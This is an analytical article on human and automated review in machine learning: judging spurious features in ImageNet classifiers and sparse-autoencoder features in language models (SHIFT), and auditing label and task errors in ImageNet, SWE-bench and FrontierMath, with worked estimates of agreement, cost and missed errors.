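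Singla and colleagues then used the core masks to make a ResNet-50 rely less on non-core regions. They added random noise to those regions in some training batches and penalised the model for being sensitive to them. Its accuracy on images with noise outside the core regions rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and its accuracy on clean images from 74.4% to 75.0%, averaged over four runs. But the test masks come from the same crowd verdicts as the training masks. If workers had wrongly accepted a background as core, the model would have learned to use it and scored higher on the test for doing so.

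### Six images without heatmaps

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), Wong, Santurkar and Mądry also asked five workers per task but showed them no heatmaps. Images of a single class have many things in common, so the researchers looked for features that two classes share and showed three images from each. Workers said whether the six images shared a pattern, described it in a few words, and decided for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. They received $0.07 per task.

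The researchers dropped tasks with fewer than three answers and weighted the majority vote by each worker's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 3, so one worker who felt sure could outvote two who felt slightly confident. Stated confidence is only a rough measure of a worker's accuracy.

Workers could name the common pattern in 20% more cases when the model had a sparse last layer, which used only 20 to 30 features per class instead of all 2,048. Simplifying the model made the judges' task easier without adding judges. Singla and Feizi object that images from different classes can also have several things in common, so they highlighted a region. Wong and colleagues tested some of the verdicts by editing photographs. When they added water to pictures of other things, the sparse model classified the edited pictures as "snorkel".

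### One researcher and a checker

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked only for harmful spurious features, which they define as those that make the model predict a class even when the object is absent. A model that relies partly on context is not necessarily faulty, since people use context too. For example, a flame is useful evidence of a match when its brightness hides the matchstick.

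Their features are not single neurons. For each class k, they applied principal component analysis to the training images, after weighting the neurons by their importance for the class. The analysis finds combinations of neurons along which the images of the class differ most. The score that the model gives class k for an image x then splits into one contribution per component, plus a constant:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + c_k$$

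One component for "hummingbird" responds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images of that class.

To choose components for inspection, the researchers took the 128 with the greatest variance in each class. For each component, they altered a plain grey image, within a fixed limit, to make that component's contribution as large as possible. They then kept the ten components whose images the model assigned to the class with the highest confidence.

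A machine-learning researcher looked at each of the ten components and marked it as spurious if it met three criteria:

- The generated picture mainly showed something that does not belong to the class.
- The five training images with the largest contributions consistently showed the same thing.
- The heatmaps lay mostly off the class object.

The generated picture makes this test stricter than the crowd workers' test. If a picture that began as plain grey shows a feeder and no bird, and the model confidently predicts "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough to cause that prediction. The crowd workers also had amplified pictures, but were told to use them only when the heatmap was unclear. In their written reasons, they wrote "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified" 29 times.

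The researcher needed about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000, and marked 337 components. A second person checked only those and rejected 15, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

### Photographs of the feature without the object

The judges' opinion can be tested against the model's behaviour. For 100 of the 322 features, each from a different class, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million photographs of OpenImages for pictures that show the spurious feature but not the object. Two people had to agree on every picture, and at least two of four classifiers had to mistake it for the class. The researchers collected 75 pictures per feature. Some photographs of bees on a bird feeder fooled all four classifiers, which labelled them "hummingbird" although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

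This is better evidence than a second round of opinions, because real photographs show that the feature alone can trigger the prediction. Three of the four classifiers were ordinary ones, which also suggests that the faults are not limited to the robust model in which the researcher found them. But the researchers selected the 100 features and kept only pictures that fooled at least two classifiers, so the result doesn't provide a false alarm rate for all 322 features.

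The researchers also used the photographs to score other classifiers. For each class, the score is the probability that an ordinary test image of the object gets a higher class probability than a picture of the spurious feature alone. A model that scores 1 always ranks the real object higher, but it may still misclassify many of the pictures of the spurious feature, so a high score does not mean that the fault is gone.

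### Repairing the classifier

SpuFix, the repair that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, subtracts the contribution of each spurious component from the class score whenever that contribution is positive:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}$$

Here S_k is the set of components that the two judges called spurious for class k. A feeder can no longer count as evidence of a hummingbird, but the rest of the model stays the same and needs no retraining. To repair another classifier, the researchers find the direction in its last layer that best tracks each spurious component across the training images. They can therefore reuse the 322 judgments on any ImageNet classifier.

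| Classifier | Spurious score before | Spurious score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| BEiT-L, pre-trained on a larger set | 0.921 | 0.927 | 88.6% | 88.6% |

The repair helped the robust model most, because the researcher had found the components there. Stronger classifiers had less to gain and improved less. The robust model's gain is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used the same components to rank the test photographs. They therefore gathered another 30 pictures of feeders, canal-side buildings and American flags, chosen without any model. The original model wrongly predicted "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole" for 21 of the 30, and the repaired one for 7.

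Judging by the accuracy figures, false alarms among the 322 were probably few, or at least did little harm. If the judges had often marked core components as spurious, SpuFix would have removed good evidence and the models would have recognised fewer ordinary test images. The robust model lost only 0.6 percentage points. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute part of this loss to images in which the object is hardly visible, such as ice hockey scenes without a puck, which the model had classified correctly for the wrong reason. A wrong judgement also does less damage here than in FIND, because SpuFix changes the score of only one class.

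### Judgements and hours

Workers in the crowd study earned $0.10 per task and an average of $8 per hour, so each judgement took roughly 45 seconds.

| | Salient ImageNet, all classes | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features shown | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Judges | Five workers for each | One researcher, and a checker for 337 |
| Judgements | 25,000 | 10,337 |
| Working time | About 310 hours | About 13 hours, plus the check |
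| Spurious features | 630 in 357 classes | 322 in 233 classes |

The crowd workers were paid about $2,500 for their verdicts, not counting the second study. The researcher's 13 hours would have cost that much only at about $190 an hour. Most of the saving came from speed, since the researcher spent 4.5 seconds on each component. Expertise may have helped, but the tasks also differed. Each worker read about the class and wrote a reason, while the researcher went through ten components of the same class and chose between two buttons.

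The table does not show which group judges better, because the two groups judged different features, saw different displays and applied different criteria. The crowd's 630 features include many that Neuhaus and colleagues would not have counted even if both groups had judged perfectly. For a fair comparison, the researcher would have to answer the workers' question about some of the same 5,000 pairs.

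Wang and colleagues, some of whom worked on the crowd study, later came to favour a single judge. They estimate that one person with a suitable interface needs no more than 30 to 40 seconds per class, or 8 to 11 hours for all of ImageNet. They also suggest that the judge could be replaced by a segmentation model that outlines the object and a program that flags a feature as spurious if most of its heatmap falls outside the outline. This would answer the workers' question automatically, but establishing whether the feature is harmful would still require something like the photographs without the object.

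### Features that the workers never saw

The crowd study did not find the bird feeder, and Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in the photograph test. The problem was the choice of neurons, not the workers' judgment. Neuhaus and colleagues compared the two methods on the same robust model and found that the five top neurons of a class often respond to nearly the same images. For "badger", three of the five have exactly the same top five images. The workers cast 15 votes on what was effectively one feature and never saw other patterns in the class, so more votes would not have helped.

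The duplicates also show that close votes are unstable. Four of the top five neurons for "groom" respond to very similar images, yet the workers labeled three of them spurious and one core. Three of these labels were decided 3 to 2 and the other 4 to 1, so the twenty votes were split about evenly. When workers are that divided, each label is close to a coin toss, and all four neurons would get the same label only about one time in eight.

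Requiring both judges to agree only partly prevents such contradictions, though Neuhaus and colleagues argue that this rule of theirs does prevent them. Two undecided judges, each as likely to say "spurious" as not, would both say it a quarter of the time, and their combined verdicts on four such features would still conflict about two times in three. A likelier reason for the consistent verdicts is that one person saw all the components of a class in succession, and that the components overlapped less to begin with. Crowd workers could have the same advantage if each task showed them similar features side by side.

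### False alarms and misses

The checker reviewed only the 337 components that the researcher had marked, instead of all 10,000, so the second opinion added very little work. But the checker could not catch any spurious components that the researcher had missed, and could add new misses by rejecting a component that was in fact spurious.

Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 components are really spurious, and that each judge recognises 90% of those and wrongly marks 0.5% of the others. If the judges err independently, the numbers are as follows:

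| | Marked | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the screening | 408 | 48 | 40 |
| After the check | 324 | 0 or 1 | 76 |

The check removes almost all the false alarms and nearly doubles the misses. In practice, the second person probably rejects fewer components than this, whether they were marked correctly or wrongly, because people tend to agree when they know a colleague has already marked an item.

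The design suits SpuFix, where a false alarm removes good evidence but a miss leaves the model unchanged. It suits an audit before deployment less well, because the danger there is overlooking a feature. For such an audit, two people would have to screen all the components separately and discuss every one that either marked. At the researcher's pace, this would take another 13 hours.

A much smaller effort would at least show roughly how many spurious features the screening misses. A second person could screen 100 randomly chosen classes in 75 minutes without seeing the researcher's marks. Those classes would contain about 1,000 components, of which the researcher had marked about 34. Scaling up the number of additional spurious components the second person found would give an estimate for the whole set.

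## Sparse features in language models: judgements by the researchers themselves

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for repairing classifiers built on language models, and tested it on the collection of biographies that FIND had used. SHIFT relied on the researchers' own judgement, and they report no second opinion, whereas the researcher who screened 10,000 ImageNet components had a colleague to check the marked ones.

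A language model represents each word of a text as a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number in the list usually responds to several unrelated things, so people cannot say what it stands for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite the whole list as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

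Here v_i is the direction for feature i, f_i is the feature's strength, b is a constant and ε is the remainder that the autoencoder fails to capture. Training penalises both the remainder and the total strength of the features, so most features are at zero for any given word. The dictionaries in SHIFT had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and the remainder made up 1% to 15% of the variance. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as women's names, and a researcher can remove a feature by setting its strength to zero.

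### 67 features and 55 removals

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly, whereas in FIND's biographies it was a useful but imperfect clue to the occupation. Because the training labels fit both gender and profession, somebody has to decide which one the classifier should learn.

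To find the features that the classifier used, the researchers estimated how much its error on the training biographies would change if they removed each feature:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

C(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Calculating every feature's effect on this probability separately would take too long, so the researchers approximated the effects from gradients and kept the 67 features whose average effect exceeded a threshold.

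For each of the 67 features, the researchers looked at the passages in a general text collection that activated it most strongly, and at the words whose probability changed most when the feature was removed. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession. One of these responded to words about women in biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse". After setting the 55 features to zero, they could also retrain the last step of the classifier on the same one-sided biographies.

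They then tested each version on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the one the person's gender would suggest. A perfect classifier of professions would have a gender accuracy of 50%.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst of the four groups | Male nurses and female professors (calculated) |
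|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 84.2% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

The last column shows average accuracy for male nurses and female professors, who break the pattern. It is calculated from the first two columns as profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50 points, because an answer about a male nurse or a female professor matches exactly one of the two labels, while an answer about a male professor or a female nurse matches both or neither. The original classifier got three quarters of the people who break the pattern wrong, and the retrained one is nearly as good as a classifier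 trained on balanced data.

Retraining also checks the judgements. On the training biographies, a classifier gains as much from using gender as from using profession. If the researchers had overlooked strong gender features, retraining would probably have given them more weight, as seems to have happened with FIND's abuse classifier after the crowd's repair. Instead, gender accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.0%, so the features the researchers kept probably carried little information about gender.

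### Comparison with gender labels

Marks and colleagues compared their own choices with what they call the feature skyline. They used the gender labels of the balanced biographies to rank the same 67 features by their effect on predicting gender, then removed the top 55. Profession accuracy was the same as when they removed the features they had chosen themselves, and gender accuracy differed by 0.3 points. People who read each feature's examples therefore did about as well as a procedure that used the gender labels of everyone in the test data, which is good evidence that their judgements, taken together, were sound.

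The result is weaker evidence about individual verdicts, because any two selections of 55 features out of 67 share at least 43, and two random ones would share about 45. The researchers were in effect choosing which 12 features to keep, and they did not test how well the classifier does when those 12 are picked at random. The skyline ranks features only by their contribution to predicting gender and ignores their contribution to predicting the profession, so it is not the best possible selection.

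The reported worst-group accuracy is 76.0% for the researchers' choices and 62.9% for the skyline, but the lower figure is inconsistent with the other two in its row. If male nurses and female professors average 84.2%, neither group can be below 68.4%, even if the classifier gets everyone in the other group right. The remaining two groups average 92.8%, so neither of them can be at 62.9% either. The figure may come from a different sample of biographies or be an error. Until someone recalculates it, it is safer to conclude that the judges matched the skyline than that they beat it.

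Two other comparisons concern the kind of help people gave. The researchers had planned to run SHIFT on neurons, the individual numbers in the model's activations, but gave up because they could interpret hardly any of them. More judges would have had the same difficulty, and even when gender labels were used to choose the neurons, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%. In the other comparison, people contributed a list of 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure". A classifier that saw only how closely a biography resembled each of these words reached 83.3%, with 67.7% for the worst group. One person could probably write such a list in a few minutes. SHIFT took 67 judgements, and its profession accuracy was about five points higher, or ten with retraining.

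### How much other judges would differ

Marks and colleagues do not report how many of them judged each feature or whether they disagreed. They present only one set of verdicts and one repaired classifier, so their results cannot show how much another judge's verdicts would differ or how much the differences would affect the repaired classifier.

These judges also had advantages that others may lack. SHIFT is meant for faults that nobody knows about in advance, but its inventors had put the gender bias into the training data. Many of the 67 features responded to gendered pronouns or names, so a word list could have caught them, as in FIND.

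The features were also unusually easy to interpret. In a separate study, Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. The 30 most influential features of the biography classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen features and 36.0 for the classifier's most influential neurons. Judges would probably disagree more about a classifier that relied on features of ordinary interpretability.

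The raters in that study were machine-learning researchers from an online community interested in AI safety, although the paper calls them crowdworkers. Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would have varied more. They also noticed that raters commonly made the mistake of describing features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooking the grammar, such as plural nouns. Marks and colleagues suggest testing other versions of the instructions to reduce this error.

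The effect of different verdicts would be easy to measure, because the code, data and autoencoders are public. Reversing one verdict at a time would give 67 altered classifiers, none of which needs training. Testing them would show which features matter enough to warrant a second opinion. Five people who had not been told about the gender bias could then judge the same 67 features, making 335 judgements in all. Each person's verdicts would produce a repaired classifier, and the spread in the five classifiers' test results would show how much the repair depends on who judges the features.

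### Several raters, but one rating per feature

Developers of sparse autoencoders recruit several raters, often to divide the work among them. To compare gated autoencoders, a design from 2024, with the standard kind, five raters judged 150 features from one language model and seven judged 192 from another. With few exceptions, they did not know where a feature came from. Only one rater judged each feature, so nobody can calculate how well the raters agreed. A comparison of JumpReLU autoencoders with two rival designs was similar. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, for a total of 405 ratings, but the paper reports no measure of agreement.

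This is a sensible way to compare designs. Suppose that developers can afford N ratings and collect k of them for each feature. With σ_F² for the variance between features and σ_R² for the variance between ratings of the same feature, the average score has a variance of

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{k\,\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_R^2}{N}.$$

For a fixed number of ratings, rating many features once gives a more precise average than rating fewer features twice. In the comparison of gated and standard sparse autoencoders, each rater also judged features from both designs, so a strict rater would not put either design at a disadvantage. The result was still inconclusive. Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

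A repair like SHIFT acts on individual features, so errors in single ratings no longer average out. The studies that showed that people can interpret sparse features are therefore little help in deciding how many people should judge each one. If all five JumpReLU raters had judged the same 20 additional features, the total would have risen from 405 ratings to 505, and the extra ratings could have been used to estimate agreement between raters.

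### Agreement between raters in 2026

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured agreement. They built an automated agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might respond to words about tourism and make the names of destinations more likely. Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated the agent's explanations for 40 features without seeing each other's answers or the automated scores.

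The two judges agreed on whether the explanation of the connection was plausible enough to pass for 37 of the 40 features (kappa 0.83). They agreed for only 28 features on whether the input and output expressed the same concept, different but related concepts, or concepts with no established connection (kappa 0.58). Two people with similar training who look at the same evidence can therefore agree closely on one question and much less on another.

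Forty features are too few to estimate these numbers precisely. Agreement on 37 of 40 is compatible with a true rate of about 80% to 97%, which would put kappa between roughly 0.54 and 0.94. Liu and colleagues also chose the features to cover low, middle and high automated scores, so the sample has more clear cases at both ends than a narrower one would, and clear cases are easier to agree on.

In SHIFT, a judge decides whether a feature is relevant to the task, which neither question covers. An explanation can be plausible and still leave that open. If judges agreed on relevance as often as the two researchers did on plausibility, they would differ on about 5 of SHIFT's 67 features. At the lower agreement rate, they would differ on about 20, more than the 12 that Marks and colleagues kept.

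In *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators from a university worked on 30 features. The only qualification the paper mentions is high-school-level English. For each feature, each annotator read 15 passages that activated it, wrote a short description of it and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. Each person's 450 predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini, a language model that did the same task, 97.3% of the time on average.

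They do not report how often the annotators agreed, but each annotator's match rate with GPT-5-mini lets us set a lower limit on that agreement. The annotators differed from GPT-5-mini on 2.2%, 3.3% and 2.4% of the predictions. On a yes-or-no question, two people can disagree only where exactly one of them differs from the model, so no pair of annotators disagreed on more than 5.7%. This suggests that people without special training can recognise what activates a feature, at least for most of these 30. But these are raw rates, which overstate the annotators' skill if most of the new passages do not activate the feature. The annotators' scores for each feature matched GPT-5-mini's less closely, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the annotator.

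### Replacing the person in SHIFT

Developers who want to compare dozens of autoencoders cannot ask a person to inspect features for each one. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, therefore turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoder quality. Marks and Rager, who had worked on the original method, were among them. The test measures how much of the possible improvement a repair achieves:

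$$S = \frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the right concept. By this formula, the researchers' own judgements in the first SHIFT experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before retraining.

In one version of the test, an automated judge does the rating instead of a person. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that newer ones have since replaced. It received five passages that activated the feature and five words that the feature made more likely, then rated how closely the feature was related to each concept, from 0 to 4. It often gave related features a 0, so Karvonen and colleagues counted any score of 1 or more as a relation.

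They labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the model's instructions after looking at the cases where it disagreed with them. Kappa between the model and the hand labels was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, which they considered sufficient. If half of the features were related to gender, a kappa of 0.44 would mean agreement on 72% of them. Even that may be optimistic, because they seem to have measured kappa on the same examples they had used to improve the instructions. They also don't report a measure of agreement between two people on these examples, so it is unclear how much of the low kappa is due to the model's mistakes and how much to ambiguous features.

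The other version uses no judge. It trains a second classifier to predict gender and removes the features that contribute most to that classifier's predictions, the same idea as the feature skyline. This takes seconds, so developers can run the test repeatedly while an autoencoder is training. Across autoencoders, scores with and without the automated judge correlated at 0.81. The judge therefore made a limited difference to which autoencoders looked good, though the correlation does not show that the judge's verdicts on individual features were right. Karvonen and colleagues still see some value in the judge as a check that the removed features are interpretable.

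Choosing features by score requires gender labels, and SHIFT was useful for debugging because it worked without them. Someone must already know that gender is the problem and have data in which gender and profession are not perfectly correlated. With such data, a developer could often train a better classifier directly. This requirement does not matter when comparing autoencoders, because the developers plant the fault themselves. Jin and colleagues use a test of this kind to compare their autoencoder with earlier designs. When nobody has identified the fault, a person or an automated judge still has to look at the features and decide which belong to the task.

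Automated judges have improved since 2024, but evidence on how well they judge features is still limited. Liu and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for scoring. On the plausibility question, its pass decisions matched one researcher's for 38 of the 40 features and the other's for 37. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, rescored explanations from the full set of 250 features, the two models agreed on 80.4% of the decisions. Agreement may have been lower because the 40 features were easier to judge than the rest, or because GPT-5.6 Sol applies the criteria differently. Human ratings of a larger random sample would help distinguish these possibilities and show whether the two researchers still agree closely on more features.

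## Reviewing model errors that may be errors in the test

Developers usually count an output as an error because it differs from an answer key or fails an automatic check. Either can be wrong, so someone has to confirm that the model is at fault before anyone repairs it. Otherwise the repair may teach the model to give a wrong answer.

The stronger the model, the more of its apparent errors are faults in the test. Let e be the share of items on which the test rejects correct answers, and a the share of the sound items that the model gets right. If the model fails all the faulty items, the share of its failures that are due to the test is

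$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-a)}.$$

If 16% of a test's items are faulty and a model fails all of them, then 23% of its failures come from faulty items when it solves 35% of the sound ones, and 66% when it solves 90%. Reviewing the failures of strong models is therefore a good way to find faulty items, but the share of faulty items among those failures is much higher than in the whole test.

### Crowd workers and experts on ImageNet labels

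Each ImageNet photograph has a single label, even if it shows several objects. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten data sets, including ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. An algorithm compared each label with a classifier's predictions and flagged 5,440 of the ImageNet images because another class seemed more likely.

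Five Mechanical Turk workers saw each flagged image beside examples of the labelled class and the class the classifier predicted. They said whether the image showed the labelled class, the predicted class, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong unless at least three workers chose the labelled class. By this rule, 2,916 of the flagged labels (54%) were wrong.

This rule counts divided votes against the label, and no answer had a majority on 598 of the 2,916 images. On 1,428 others, most workers preferred the classifier's class. All five chose it for 468 of these images and exactly three chose it for another 468, so a third of the proposed corrections had the narrowest possible majority.

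Experts then reviewed 1,934 images, about half of which had been flagged. At least two experts judged each image. They looked up unfamiliar classes and spent 67 seconds on average, compared with 5 seconds for a crowd worker. They disagreed on 23% of the images and settled those together.

| | Label wrong | Classifier's class correct | Both correct | Neither correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged images, crowd | 42.2% | 24.7% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
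| Flagged images, experts | 41.4% | 17.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| Unflagged images, experts | 16.0% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 3.7% |

The crowd and the experts rejected almost the same share of labels on the same flagged images. This does not prove that they rejected the same labels, but it suggests that five quick answers from laypeople are enough to estimate how many flagged labels are wrong. Compared with the experts, the crowd was less reliable at identifying the correct label and accepted the classifier's suggestion more often. One image labelled "tick" shows a camel spider, but both the classifier and the workers identified it as a scorpion. Additional laypeople would probably have made the same mistake.

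The experts also found errors in 16% of the unflagged images, many of which show objects from two classes. Because the algorithm had left 89% of the images unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that nearly 20% of the labels are wrong, instead of the 6% that the crowd had confirmed. The crowd therefore found less than a third of the errors, and more votes on the flagged images would not have found the rest.

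Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 classifiers on the full set. But on the 1,428 images with a corrected label, the best classifier fell to 29th place and the worst, ResNet-18, rose to first. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that larger models had learned the labelling mistakes. The way these images were selected may explain part of the reversal, since a ResNet-50 had proposed the corrected labels and a ResNet-50 ranked second on these images.

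### A panel that discussed disagreements

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large classifier, ViT-3B, made on about 20,000 ImageNet images. These mistakes remained even though an earlier panel of three experts had listed several acceptable labels for many of the images. In 221 cases, ViT-3B gave an answer that no earlier model had given, so nobody had judged whether it was acceptable.

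The five researchers served as the panel, and each judged all 221 new answers. When they disagreed about an image, they discussed it, let the minority argue its case, and then took a majority vote. A tie counted as unclear. They decided that the model was right or the label was wrong in 140 cases.

The panel then re-examined the other 536 apparent mistakes and cleared another 158. At most 81 of those were answers the earlier experts had not judged, so the panel overturned at least 77 of the earlier experts' 455 verdicts. In some cases, those experts had overlooked an object in the picture or given a verdict that conflicted with a labelling guide they wrote only later. In total, 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) were not clear mistakes. The model's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

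Vasudevan and colleagues report that sometimes one panelist found decisive evidence that the other four had missed. In one case, ViT-3B had labelled a yellow car as a taxi, although nothing else about the car identified it as one. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of taxis in that city and found the same car model and licence plate design. In a vote without discussion, a panelist with such evidence could be outvoted four to one. Groups of doctors also settle disagreements about medical images through discussion.

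The answer key still needed correcting after the review. When the researchers tested a stronger classifier on the corrected labels, it gave 198 answers that nobody had reviewed. The same panel found that 82 were correct and another 10 were for images with faulty labels.

### Three developers per coding problem

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can fix problems in real software. The model receives the code of an open-source Python project and an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or a request for a change. Programmers had already resolved each issue, and the model's solution must pass the tests that accompanied theirs. The model cannot see these tests, which sometimes require things the issue does not mention.

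OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such problems. OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 problems, with three reviewers per problem. To qualify, the developers had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's own engineers had labelled. They did not have to know the projects already but had time to study the code. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* explained that whoever attempts a problem sees the issue but not the original solution.

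The developers rated the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the tests on scales from 0 to 3, where 2 and 3 meant a serious flaw. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three developers' ratings, so one developer's rating could remove a problem. The screening removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

This rule misses few flawed problems but discards many sound ones. If each developer independently recognises 70% of the flawed problems, all three will miss only 2.7% of them. If each also wrongly rejects 10% of the sound problems, the rule will discard 27% of the sound ones.

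### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on a second review of 138 problems, out of 500, that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem separately, and another team checked every flaw any of them reported.

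They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the issue. A correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26 problems, the tests checked functions missing from the description, and the remaining 7 had other flaws.

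Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified would be flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests language models, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% was flawed, partly because three people had reviewed each problem. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

The audit gives a rough idea of how many flawed problems the 2024 developers missed. About 539 problems passed the screening, so a rate of 16.4% would mean that about 88 of them were flawed. If the three developers worked independently, each would have recognised at most about 59% of the flaws, even assuming that all 1,160 rejected problems really were flawed. Alternatively, each may have recognised more than that but missed the same flaws as the others, or the later engineers may have applied a stricter standard.

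If each developer independently recognised 59% of the flaws, using six developers instead of three would have reduced the 88 missed problems to about 6. Extra reviewers would have helped much less if they tended to miss the same flaws. We can't tell from the audit which was the case, because OpenAI both doubled the number of reviewers and gave them problems that a capable model kept failing. A fairer test would have three new developers review the same 138 problems under the 2024 instructions, without telling them how the problems were selected.

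### Agents and engineers on SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but it withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks after examining their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents built on Codex, its coding system, investigated each task several times. The agents could search the project's code, run tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, counting 200 tasks as broken.

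In the other review, five experienced engineers judged every flagged task. They had to form an opinion from the task description, the tests and the original solution before they saw the automated analysis or a model's attempt. This order makes it less likely that all five will adopt the same mistaken analysis. They sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review, and identified 249 broken tasks.

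The two counts correspond to 27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark. The engineers made at least 1,430 separate judgements, and the researcher made 286. When the agent review assigned a type of fault to a task, the engineers' judgements matched it in 74% of cases. The engineers more often chose several types for one task. OpenAI describes the agent review as conservative, but without an independent check of the disputed tasks, it is unclear how many faulty tasks the agents missed and how many tasks the engineers wrongly marked as faulty.

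Neither group reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks. If 10% of those were also broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark. Mixing a few dozen unflagged tasks into the review without telling the reviewers would have given an estimate of this rate and shown how often the reviewers call a sound task broken.

### Expert review of FrontierMath

FrontierMath contains unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch AI developed it with more than 60 mathematicians (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Expert mathematicians checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity. When Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed a second time, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. It estimated that 7% of the problems in the original release were erroneous.

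Both estimates were far too low. In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these flags were valid but had people review the problems before it published corrected scores. The notice does not name the models used or describe how they checked the problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that by 12 June Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. It corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, so errors were about as common there as in the rest. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

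The early second review used a random sample, so a bias towards difficult problems cannot explain why it found so few errors. Even a small sample of 30 problems would almost never show a 5% error rate if the true rate were near 42%. The reviewers probably missed errors that a more thorough check would have found. Some of the later corrections may also have fixed minor faults that the reviewers would not have counted as errors.

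### What the later reviewers could see

| Review | Items reviewed | Judges per item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 flagged by an algorithm | Five crowd workers | 54% wrong labels |
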